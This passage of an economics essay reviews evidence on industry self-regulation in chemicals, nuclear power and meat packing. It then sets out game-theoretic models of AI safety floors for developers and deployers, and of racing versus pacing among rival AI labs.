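The problem for chemical companies was instead that the public blamed all of them for each other's accidents. The worst accident, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and that people who didn't live near a plant didn't distinguish between chemical companies.

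Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured this shared blame by looking at other chemical companies' share prices in the five days after an accident at one of them. The average accident lowered the share prices of other firms with operations in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent before Bhopal and about 1.1 per cent after it.

Blame can spread even when buyers know who made a product. Barnett and King cite earlier research on the car industry, in which General Motors lost more from a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the company that issued the recall did. The same could happen among AI developers.

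The industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. But the codes set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste with a programme to use less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive.

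The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of the study it had expelled none. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust rules often restrict how far competitors can penalise each other for breaking a collective agreement. Expulsion might not have been much of a threat anyway. Nash observes that firms can enjoy many of the benefits of trade associations, such as the results of lobbying, without joining.

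There were still reasons to think the programme might work. Executives might be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, and companies could learn from each other how to reduce waste. But a heavy polluter could also join to improve its reputation and change nothing. King and Lenox tested which effect was stronger.

They used the emissions figures that manufacturing plants have to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, starting before the programme did. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far above or below that figure it was. This let them compare a firm with others that made similar things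 and see whether it was improving or worsening relative to them.

Firms that joined were larger and better known than other chemical firms, and they polluted more than their size and products would predict. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the usual year-to-year variation between firms. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that estimate relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is fairly good evidence that membership didn't speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed it down.

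The industry as a whole did much better, cutting its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention at the firms outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, and so looked dirtier than they were. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

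Responsible Care did little or nothing for emissions, but it seems to have benefited the companies. Barnett and King found that after it began, an average accident at one firm had a negligible effect on the share prices of the others. They checked whether this was because investors were forgetting about Bhopal and found no sign of it. Non-members gained as much as members, so it is odd that any firm paid to take part, though large firms with famous names may have had enough at stake to pay anyway.

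Responsible Care may therefore have been a Pareto improvement for the firms while doing little for people living near their plants. King and Lenox explain how this could happen by comparing the chemical industry with fishing. Overfishing directly hurts the people who fish, so an agreement among them has to protect the fish. Pollution hurts chemical companies mainly through their reputation, which a trade association can improve without reducing pollution.

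The programme may have done more to prevent accidents. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. This is plausible because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own staff, whereas most of the harm from emissions falls on other people.

### What outside certification changed

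If the programme failed because nobody checked on its members, independent inspection should have helped. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that a voluntary system of peer review began in 1996. In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced compulsory certification by independent auditors. The scheme started in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits and must renew the certificate every three years.

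Third-party certification had no measurable effect on pollution. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members' plants with others, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Emissions at members' plants did not fall any faster relative to the rest after certification began. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

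King himself was more hopeful in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, where he credited the industry with bringing in outside verification and a system for disciplining firms, and reported signs that the changes were working. But the environmental evidence he cited came from a 2005 article, which was too early to test the compulsory audits. The American Chemistry Council still uses these audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports nearly 1,200 facilities under third-party audit and a 6 per cent fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but does not compare members with non-members.

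The auditors were probably checking the wrong thing. They certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but a company could have an excellent system with modest goals. The programme also had less left to do. Vidovic and colleagues report that government rules covered 75 per cent of its original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988. A bad audit still had little consequence for a company, since the association had yet to expel anyone for breaking the codes.

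### The nuclear operators' institute

US electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They wanted to prevent another accident at any plant, including plants they didn't own. Barnett and King, writing in 2008, cite research showing that the accident lowered the market value of electric utilities generally, and add that regulators had approved no new US nuclear plant since the accident. The institute's founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," and Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

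Like the chemical association, the institute is a private body run for its members, but it inspects them. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit and grade each plant. The chief executives then hear the grades at a closed meeting, where they can see who is putting the others at risk. The utilities also jointly own an insurer that uses the grades to help set premiums, so a badly run plant can cost its owner money every year, even if nothing goes wrong.

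The institute can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. According to King and Lenox, the institute has twice shown the commission its assessment of a member. The commission then carried out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The small number of referrals, two in about twenty years, could mean that the threat works, since a strong enough threat rarely has to be carried out.

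This arrangement may work better than direct regulation in one respect. Engineers will probably tell a visiting colleague things they wouldn't tell a government inspector, as long as they expect the conversation to stay private. Each referral to the regulator risks some of that trust, so the institute has a reason to threaten referral only in serious cases.

Nuclear operators also had less to gain from skimping on safety than most firms do. King and Lenox note that there were fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies and that government regulation limited competition between them. A utility that spent more on safety than its neighbours didn't usually lose customers to them. In the two-firm table, this means the gain from skipping the safety work was much less than 1, so a fairly weak penalty could outweigh it. There are also few frontier AI developers, but they compete directly for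 customers.

Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but this is harder to verify than the findings on Responsible Care. Every US operator belonged, so there were no non-members for comparison, and the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The absence of another serious accident is also weak evidence, because a long run without one can be likely even if the institute had no effect. Suppose 100 reactors each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious accident every year. The chance of twenty years without one would be about 67 per cent, and halving the risk at every reactor would raise that only to about 82 per cent.

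### Meat inspection

Meat packers accepted a stronger measure than peer inspection because they had lost the trust of foreign governments. In the early 1880s, several European countries shut out American pork for fear of trichinosis, a disease people catch by eating undercooked meat infected with a parasitic worm. A packer could promise that its pork was safe, but a customs officer in Hamburg could not check. The 1891 export inspections that McQuade and colleagues mention gave packers a certificate from an inspector who had less reason to lie than they did.

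Germany lifted its ban later that year, which suggests that the inspections worked. But the two governments settled a dispute over sugar tariffs at the same time, so the certificate may not have been the only reason.

In 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing houses, Congress extended mandatory inspection to meat sold across state lines. The large packers fought over the terms, including who would pay for the inspectors, and Congress left the cost with taxpayers. This made the rule much more attractive to the packers than one they had to pay for themselves.

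Whether small packers gained is much less clear. Under the 1891 law, a small exporter got the same certificate as a large one and probably benefited. A firm that sold only locally had no foreign customers to win back, and the 1906 law required it to meet federal standards if it wanted to sell outside its state. Rebuilding a floor or a drain costs about the same whether a plant slaughters fifty animals a day or five thousand, so the cost per animal is far higher for the small plant. The 1891 law may well have been a Pareto improvement for exporters, but the 1906 law probably wasn't one for all packers.

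### What separates the cases

| Case | Number of firms | Who could see a breach | Outside sanction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette advertising | A few large ones | Anyone | Federal law | Firms obeyed, then spent more in other media |
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | 130 to 160 members in the data | Mostly the firm itself | None | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Nearly 1,200 plants by 2025 | Auditors, for management systems | Weak | No measurable change |
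| Nuclear operators | Fewer than in chemicals | Visiting peers | Regulator and insurer | Success, in Rees's judgement |
| Meat exports, from 1891 | Many, of very different sizes | Government inspectors | Federal law | Germany reopened its market |

Shared blame helps explain why firms wanted a rule, but not which rules worked. Chemical companies suffered badly from shared blame and still didn't do what they had promised. Where firms did change their behaviour, someone outside the industry could punish them. King and Lenox compare the chemical and nuclear programmes and similarly suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge it.

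These cases can't show that the sanction made the difference, though. The nuclear operators were overseen by a regulator, but they were also few, could inspect each other and hardly competed, and any of these might have been enough. The 2005 change to Responsible Care is the closest thing to an experiment, because it added outside inspection to a programme that otherwise stayed fairly similar. The change had no measurable effect, which suggests that inspection achieves little when inspectors check paperwork and no penalty follows. We can't tell from this what inspection of emissions, backed by fines, would have achieved.

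These cases are also famous partly because of how they turned out. Researchers tend to pick the nuclear institute when they want an example of success and Responsible Care when they want one of failure. Most of the cases followed a scandal or a disaster, and Nash notes that trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public already distrusts. Companies in an industry that hasn't yet had a disaster like Bhopal may find it harder to agree on standards.

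Responsible Care shows that a common interest in safety, a signed promise and regular meetings don't guarantee that firms will act. The case of the nuclear institute suggests that a private body can do much of the enforcing if a regulator backs it. But four cases can't show that voluntary programmes always fail without a legal penalty, and some evidence suggests they don't. Vidovic and colleagues found that research on US voluntary pollution programmes is sharply divided. In the two studies of ISO 14001 that they consider most systematic, certified plants cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management that relies on outside audits. No law required those plants to take part, and the audit results didn't have to be public. One possible explanation is that large customers insist on the certificate, in which case losing it would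 hurt a plant far more than a bad audit hurt a chemical company.

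## A safety floor that benefits both a model developer and the firms that build on it

Customers who insist on a standard can matter a good deal in AI, because many AI products are built by two companies. A firm that sells software to hospitals or banks often adapts a model that a larger developer trained, and the product's safety depends on both firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that legal safety floors on both firms can raise the product's safety and both firms' profits. But a weak floor on the adapting firm, with none on the developer, can make the product less safe than it would be with no law.

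### Two firms that share the revenue

The model has a developer, which builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for one use. It extends the same researchers' earlier *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), which had no regulator. In the simpler of two versions, a product's only quality is its safety, a single number that starts at zero. Events happen in this order:

1. A regulator announces a floor for the developer, for the specialist, or for both.
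2. The two firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to a safety level b₀.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level b₁, which cannot be lower than b₀.
5. The product goes on sale and the firms divide what it earns.

If either firm pulls out, both earn nothing. Otherwise, with s as the developer's share of the revenue, their profits are:

developer: s × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²

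specialist: (1 − s) × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, while c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety work is for each firm. Because costs are quadratic, each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

Laufer and colleagues work through a case in which r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. With no floors, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level the developer has reached, because any further improvement would cost more than the specialist's half of the extra revenue. The developer expects this and stops at 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625 in costs, for a profit of 0.1875.

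Now suppose the law sets a floor of 0.5 for the developer's model and 1 for the finished product. Each firm adds 0.5 at a cost of 0.25 and receives 0.5 in revenue, so each earns 0.25. Safety doubles and both firms' profits rise by a third. The law is a Pareto improvement for the two firms, though it is not strictly a uniform rule, because the two floors differ.

### Why the firms stop short on their own

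Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue that the work brings in. The tomato farmers who shared a reputation had a similar problem. The profit formulas give these results, in sixteenths of a unit:

| | Specialist adds 0.5 | Specialist adds 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer adds 0.5** | Developer 4, specialist 4 | Developer 2, specialist 5 |
| **Developer adds 0.25** | Developer 5, specialist 2 | Developer 3, specialist 3 |

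Subtract 1 from every figure and this is the same prisoner's dilemma as the first table of two firms deciding whether to test.

A promise is no more reliable here, even though the firms move in turn. The developer can foresee that once it has added 0.5, the specialist can add 0.25 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25, which leaves the developer with 0.125.

If both firms obey the floors, neither can do less than they require, so Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device. They note that the firms would be willing to pay for it, up to their combined gain. In the example, that gain is 0.125, since combined profit rises from 0.375 to 0.5. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

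The benefit to both firms doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Left alone, the developer stops where a little more safety would cost as much as it brings in, which means that 2 × c₀ × b₀ = s × r. Suppose the law makes each firm add a small amount e beyond what it would have chosen. Final safety rises by 2e, so the developer's revenue rises by 2 × s × r × e. Its costs rise by 2 × c₀ × b₀ × e + c₀ × e², and the first of those terms equals s × r × e. Subtracting the extra cost from the extra revenue leaves

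developer's gain = s × r × e − c₀ × e²

and the same steps for the specialist give

specialist's gain = (1 − s) × r × e − c₁ × e²

When e is small, e² is much smaller, so both firms gain as long as each gets some of the revenue. Each firm was already nearly indifferent to doing slightly more work itself, and now it also receives part of the revenue from its partner's extra work.

With the example's numbers, each firm gains 0.5e − e². This gain is largest when e is 0.25, which gives the floors of 0.5 and 1, and falls back to zero when e is 0.5, which gives floors of 0.75 and 1.5. A regulator could therefore triple the product's safety without leaving either firm worse off than with no law, but anything stricter would cost both firms money.

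### A floor on the specialist alone

A floor of 0.49 on the finished product, with none on the developer, lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.49. The firms could carry on as before and still meet the floor, but the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever level it starts from. If the developer does no safety work, it still receives half of the revenue, 0.245, and pays nothing, which beats the 0.1875 it earned before. The specialist has to do all the work at a cost of 0.2401 and keeps only 0.0049, but it stays in business because a tiny profit is better than none.

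Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. They prove that, in the simple version of their model, some floor just below the unregulated level always backfires if both firms get a share of the revenue. With an equal split in the example, floors below 0.375 change nothing, because the developer earns more by carrying on as before. Floors between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety to the level of the floor, a cut of up to about a quarter. Floors above 0.5 raise safety, but the developer contributes only enough to keep the specialist from quitting, and the specialist earns nothing.

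These figures fix the revenue split at one half. In their proof, Laufer and colleagues instead let the firms renegotiate the split once they know about the floor, and assume the firms choose the one that maximises their combined profit. The developer's share then rises to 351/400, or about 88 per cent. Safety is again 0.49, and the developer invests 0.245, hardly less than before, so it barely free-rides on safety. But the new split gives it a profit of about 0.37 and leaves the specialist with exactly zero.

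A specialist with some bargaining power would presumably refuse that deal. If the firms chose the split that gave them equal profits, the developer's share would be about 26 per cent by the same formulas. The developer would again invest nothing, safety would be 0.49, and each firm would earn about 0.125, a third less than with no law. So the weak floor reduces safety under all three arrangements, but whether the developer gains from it depends on how the firms bargain.

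A low safety floor for the developer doesn't solve the problem. If the finished product must reach 0.49 and the developer's model must reach 0.2, the developer still prefers to cut its safety work to 0.2. The developer's floor has to be about 0.24 before it returns to 0.25, the level it would choose voluntarily.

The second version of the model adds performance, which, like safety, costs money and brings in revenue. In a revised version of their paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one floor on the specialist alone backfires whenever both firms would invest in performance and safety without a law. Slightly higher floors on both firms still benefit both under a stricter condition. If performance work makes safety work much cheaper, for example, the market may already reward enough performance and safety, and higher floors might not raise profits. They also simulated 49,686 combinations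 of floors and revenue splits under three bargaining rules, and under each rule some floors backfired and others benefited both firms.

### Whether the developer can pass on the work

The finding that a floor can backfire is less certain than the finding that floors on both firms benefit them both. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider whose customers compete with each other, and finds that a floor on either the provider or its customers never reduces safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model, which has a simpler cost function and does not directly represent bargaining or downstream competition.

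The order of moves probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the provider does its safety work first and then negotiates its fees, so customers pay less for access if it leaves more of the work to them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on the split before the developer invests, so the developer can cut its safety work without losing any of its share. Buying access to a finished model at a listed price seems closer to Tsoy's order, while a partnership agreed during the model's development seems closer to Laufer and colleagues'. In such a partnership, a law that binds only the specialist's product poses a greater risk to the specialist.

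Tsoy finds that the provider may do too little safety work, because the work benefits every customer but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through fees. The customers would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately. In that case, a moderate safety floor on the provider raises the industry's total profit, as long as the customers still do some safety work themselves. This result is weaker than a Pareto improvement for the firms, because the provider can lose money even when total profit rises. Strict floors reduce profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

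### What a contract could do instead

The developer and the specialist already have a contract, so they could write the safety levels into it. In the example, a firm that breaks its promise to add 0.5 gains 0.0625, so a contractual penalty slightly above that would deter it if a court could reliably measure each firm's contribution. Antitrust law usually restricts quality agreements between a supplier and its customer much less than those between competitors.

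Laufer and colleagues partly accept this. They say that their floors can be read as a more elaborate contract, and that their result shows that a simple revenue split is a poor contract. A law would still help if the firms couldn't enforce such a contract themselves. A small software company has little chance of inspecting how a large developer trained its model, but a regulator could have the legal power to do so. One rule for everybody might also be cheaper than hundreds of separate negotiations. But if the regulator can't measure safety any better than the firms can, its floors will be no easier to enforce than their contract.

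The model assumes that everyone complies, which avoids this difficulty. Even with floors of 0.5 and 1, a specialist could gain 0.0625 by ignoring its floor, and it would have more reason to cheat if the law applied only to it. Suppose the developer does no safety work and relies on the specialist to meet the 0.49 floor. The specialist earns 0.0049 if it complies, but it could earn 0.0625 by adding only 0.25 of safety. The product's safety would then be 0.25, half of what it was without the law.

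### Safety that customers don't pay for

The firms gain from higher floors only because safer products bring in more money. If revenue didn't depend on safety, r would be zero and every floor would only cost both firms money, so none could be a Pareto improvement for them. A floor also couldn't backfire, because the firms would do no safety work without a law. The more customers will pay for safety, the wider the range of floors that would benefit both firms.

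The model doesn't include harm to people outside the transaction. Suppose each unit of safety earns the firms 1 in revenue and also spares outsiders harm worth 1. The best outcome for firms and outsiders combined would then be for each firm to add 1 unit, bringing final safety to 2. But each firm would receive 1 in revenue and spend 1 on safety, so neither would make a profit. The firms would lobby for floors of 0.5 and 1 and oppose anything much stricter, though outsiders would benefit from more safety. Support from both firms is therefore not evidence that a floor is high enough.

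The model also assumes that the specialist can add to the safety the developer has provided. This may be true for the accuracy of medical advice, since a company that makes hospital software can test whether an AI model recommends the right drug doses. But such a company can do little about the AI model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and it has no part in how the developer uses the AI model internally. If only the developer can make the product safer, a higher floor on the developer still helps the specialist but reduces the developer's profit, because the specialist can contribute nothing in return. The mutual benefit could therefore be small or absent for the dangers that worry people most about frontier AI models.

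In the formal model, the specialist can't lower safety, but Laufer and colleagues point out that fine-tuning (training a finished model further for a particular purpose) can undo some of the developer's safety work, especially when the developer has published the model's weights. A duty on the developer alone would then be less effective than the formulas imply. The researchers also leave for future work what happens when several specialists compete in the same field.

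Tsoy finds that competition among specialists generally leads them to do more safety work than would maximise the industry's profit, so a floor that forces them to do even more could reduce profits. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds that policies which intensify price competition among such firms can sometimes benefit the provider, the firms and consumers, but that policies which intensify competition on quality typically benefit consumers at the firms' expense. Safety is a kind of quality, so this is some reason to doubt that a floor would still benefit both the developer and the specialists in a market with many specialists.

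### Duties on developers, deployers or both

With an equal revenue split, the formulas give these results for different ways of placing the floors:

| Developer's floor | Specialist's floor | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
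| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A law that covers only the deployer, the firm that puts the product into use, can achieve a high level of safety if it is strict enough. But it may leave the deployer with no profit, so that any extra expense would push it out of the market. A law that covers only the developer can't backfire in this model. It raises safety and the deployer's profit, and a mild floor reduces the developer's profit very little. With a floor of 0.3, the developer loses 0.0025 and the deployer gains 0.025. Of the combinations in the table, only floors on both firms raise both profits.

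Legal writers reach a similar view with different arguments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law to argue that when several parties can each reduce a harm, one that faces no liability will tend to do too little to prevent it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) objects to putting the whole burden on one party because that party would have to answer for things it doesn't know about and can't control. Neither argument depends on safety being profitable, so the case for shared duties is stronger than the case that both firms would want them.

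None of this shows how strict the duties should be or what form they should take. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model is "not a measure of any existing law", and he doesn't choose between liability, audits and taxes. The example's floors are measured on an invented scale, so a regulator who wanted to avoid the range between 0.375 and 0.5 would have to know how safe real products would be without a law and how much each company contributes to that safety.

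The table also gives some reason to doubt that companies ask for regulation in order to bind themselves. The developer earns 0.25 when the law binds both firms but 0.414 when a strict law binds only the specialist. A developer interested only in profit, and confident that its share of the revenue would stay at one half, would therefore lobby for duties on its customers and none on itself. The specialist would similarly prefer a law that binds only the developer. Anthropic's June proposal puts its duties on large developers, the arrangement that costs the developer money in this model. If Anthropic has a commercial reason to want such a law, it more likely comes from its dealings with rival developers than with customers.

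## Races between rival developers

The argument for a common safety rule among AI developers began with studies of rivalry between them. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled developers that sacrifice safety to finish first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition can leave every developer with less safety than it would like, and that cooperation would benefit them all. The 2019 argument was informal, and in the 2016 model each developer decides only once. Real companies watch each other and can change speed at any time, so they might hold back together without a law.

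Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when rival AI developers could cooperate on safety. The paper appeared in September, the same month as Amodei's first essay on pacing, and starts from his proposal.

### Two firms and a moving safety level

Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, which could stand for alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Once it exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard is the rate at which this risk builds up.

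Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means moving along with safety at speed g. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's:

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if both advance equally. In one of the paper's examples α is 2, β is 1, g is one half, and the firms discount future profit at a rate r of 3 per unit of time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the hazard is the same however far ahead of safety the leading firm has got.

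If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5. In return, both are exposed to the hazard. So racing together is better for both firms if the hazard is below 0.5, and pacing together is better if it is above. As a multiple of current profit, the two are worth

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.4

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + hazard) = 1 / (2 + hazard)

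A firm that slows down alone gives up more. Suppose it has a small lead and its rival races regardless. Keeping to the safety level for a moment lets the leader avoid the hazard but reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)α = 1, so it will slow down alone only if the hazard is above 1. If the two firms are level, slowing down alone doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival's model gets ahead of safety instead.

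These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

| Hazard | Pacing together | Racing together | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing; lasting joint pacing cannot |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing; racing in every situation cannot |

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer pacing but can still get stuck racing. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a leader at the safety level with a capability of 0.2 and a rival at 0.1. If the leader waits for the rival to catch up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it gets by racing from the start. If the rival joins it in pacing instead, the leader gets 0.370 by the same formulas. The leader should therefore slow down only if it expects the rival to do so too, as in an assurance game.

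At a hazard of 0.3, a law requiring pacing would lower the value of both firms from 0.435 to 0.400, so it would not be a Pareto improvement for them. It could still benefit everyone else, since the firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits.

Faster progress in safety can change whether the firms want such a law. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5. At a hazard of 0.3, pacing is now worth 0.444 and racing still 0.435, so two firms that would have opposed a pacing law now gain from it. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that the case for pacing is stronger when safety progress is faster, risk is higher and firms are more patient.

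A pacing law can also come too late for the firms to want it. If capabilities are already ahead of safety, the firms have to pause until safety catches up, and during the pause their profits don't grow and the hazard remains. For two equally advanced firms and a hazard of 0.9, the formulas give a break-even point where capabilities lead safety by about 0.06, a gap that two racing firms build up in about 0.12 units of time. If the gap is larger, both firms would rather keep racing than pause, even though both would have preferred pacing at the start.

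### How long a firm can race in secret

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. But AI companies use models internally before releasing them, and rivals can't easily tell how capable those models are. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a detection lag L, a fixed delay before a new capability becomes visible to the rival and starts to affect profits and risk.

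Suppose both firms have been pacing, and one secretly starts to race. Its rival keeps pacing for L units of time, then notices and races too. By then the first firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it never loses. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula for the value of this breach becomes

value of racing in secret = 0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L)

which gives these results:

| Detection lag | Racing in secret | Pacing together |
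|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

If the detection lag is shorter than about 0.61, the threat of a race is enough to keep both firms pacing. A longer lag turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm gains by racing while the other paces, and racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. Both firms then race and get 0.345 each, though each would get 0.400 if both paced.

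A law could help by punishing secret racing or by shortening the lag before rivals discover it. Fudenberg and Koh favour the second and mention outside evaluators embedded in the companies, such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. If evaluators reveal a breach early enough, fear of the rival's response can deter it as a fine would. The firms still need some reason to expect each other to pace, since racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag.

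The fine might not have to be large relative to the profits at stake, because the danger of disaster already partly deters the firms from racing. In this example, a secret breach is never worth more than 0.417, however long it stays hidden, so an expected penalty of a little over 4 per cent of the value of pacing would deter it. For a company that expects future profits worth $1 trillion, 4 per cent is still $40 billion.

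The firms need faster detection if the danger worries them less. Joint pacing can survive a detection lag of up to about 0.35 at a hazard of 0.8, but only 0.09 at 0.6. It fails at any lag if the hazard is below 0.5, and can survive at any lag if the hazard is 1 or higher.

The example shows that a critical lag can exist, but its 0.61 units can't be translated into months to estimate how long a real lag would be. At a discount rate of 3, profit one unit from now is worth 5 per cent of profit today. For a company that discounts at 10 per cent a year, one unit would therefore be 30 years and the longest workable lag about 18 years. But on that scale, a firm racing against a rival that stood still would need 30 years to multiply its profit by seven, and AI companies expect to grow much faster.

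### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

A company might develop AI quickly even without competitors, because it wants the profits sooner. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate this motive from the effects of rivalry. In his model, three identical labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Getting there earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

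Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a lab accepted it. He calls this the hurdle. Under one rule for all the labs, the hurdle is just the monthly discount rate r, 0.25 per cent. For N labs that decide separately, it is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds and π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. With three labs, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent. Impatience accounts for 0.25 of this. Another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the three labs would if they decided together.

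Gan then calculates what happens if he removes one or both of the effects of rivalry:

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs count all the hazard they create but still compete | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
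| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The full common rule is close to a ban on capability research, so the version with a 12-month limit is more realistic. Both would be Pareto improvements for the labs. Under the paper's payoff formula, the full rule more than triples each lab's expected payoff, and the 12-month version roughly doubles it.

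The contest's share of the danger depends on the order in which Gan removes the two effects. The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. If he removes the contest first, the chance falls by 63 points, or about 91 per cent of the gap. If he removes it second, its share is only 39 per cent. The order matters because each effect makes the other worse. The average over the two orders is about 65 per cent.

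These figures describe a scenario, and the 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose κ so that racing labs would spend exactly half of their computing power on capability research. His result therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race at that speed, but it isn't evidence that rivalry makes labs race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent.

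The lower figure also affects whether every lab would want the rule. Suppose one lab were sure to win the race, but a common rule would reduce its chance of winning to one in three. Under the payoff formula, the lab should still prefer the rule if the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, because the prize is worth little when disaster is likely. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent, it should prefer to race, even if the rule would remove all danger without causing delay. A clear leader that doubts the danger is then like the market leader in the two-firm example whose profit fell from 5 to 4. It would more readily accept a common rule that preserved its lead.

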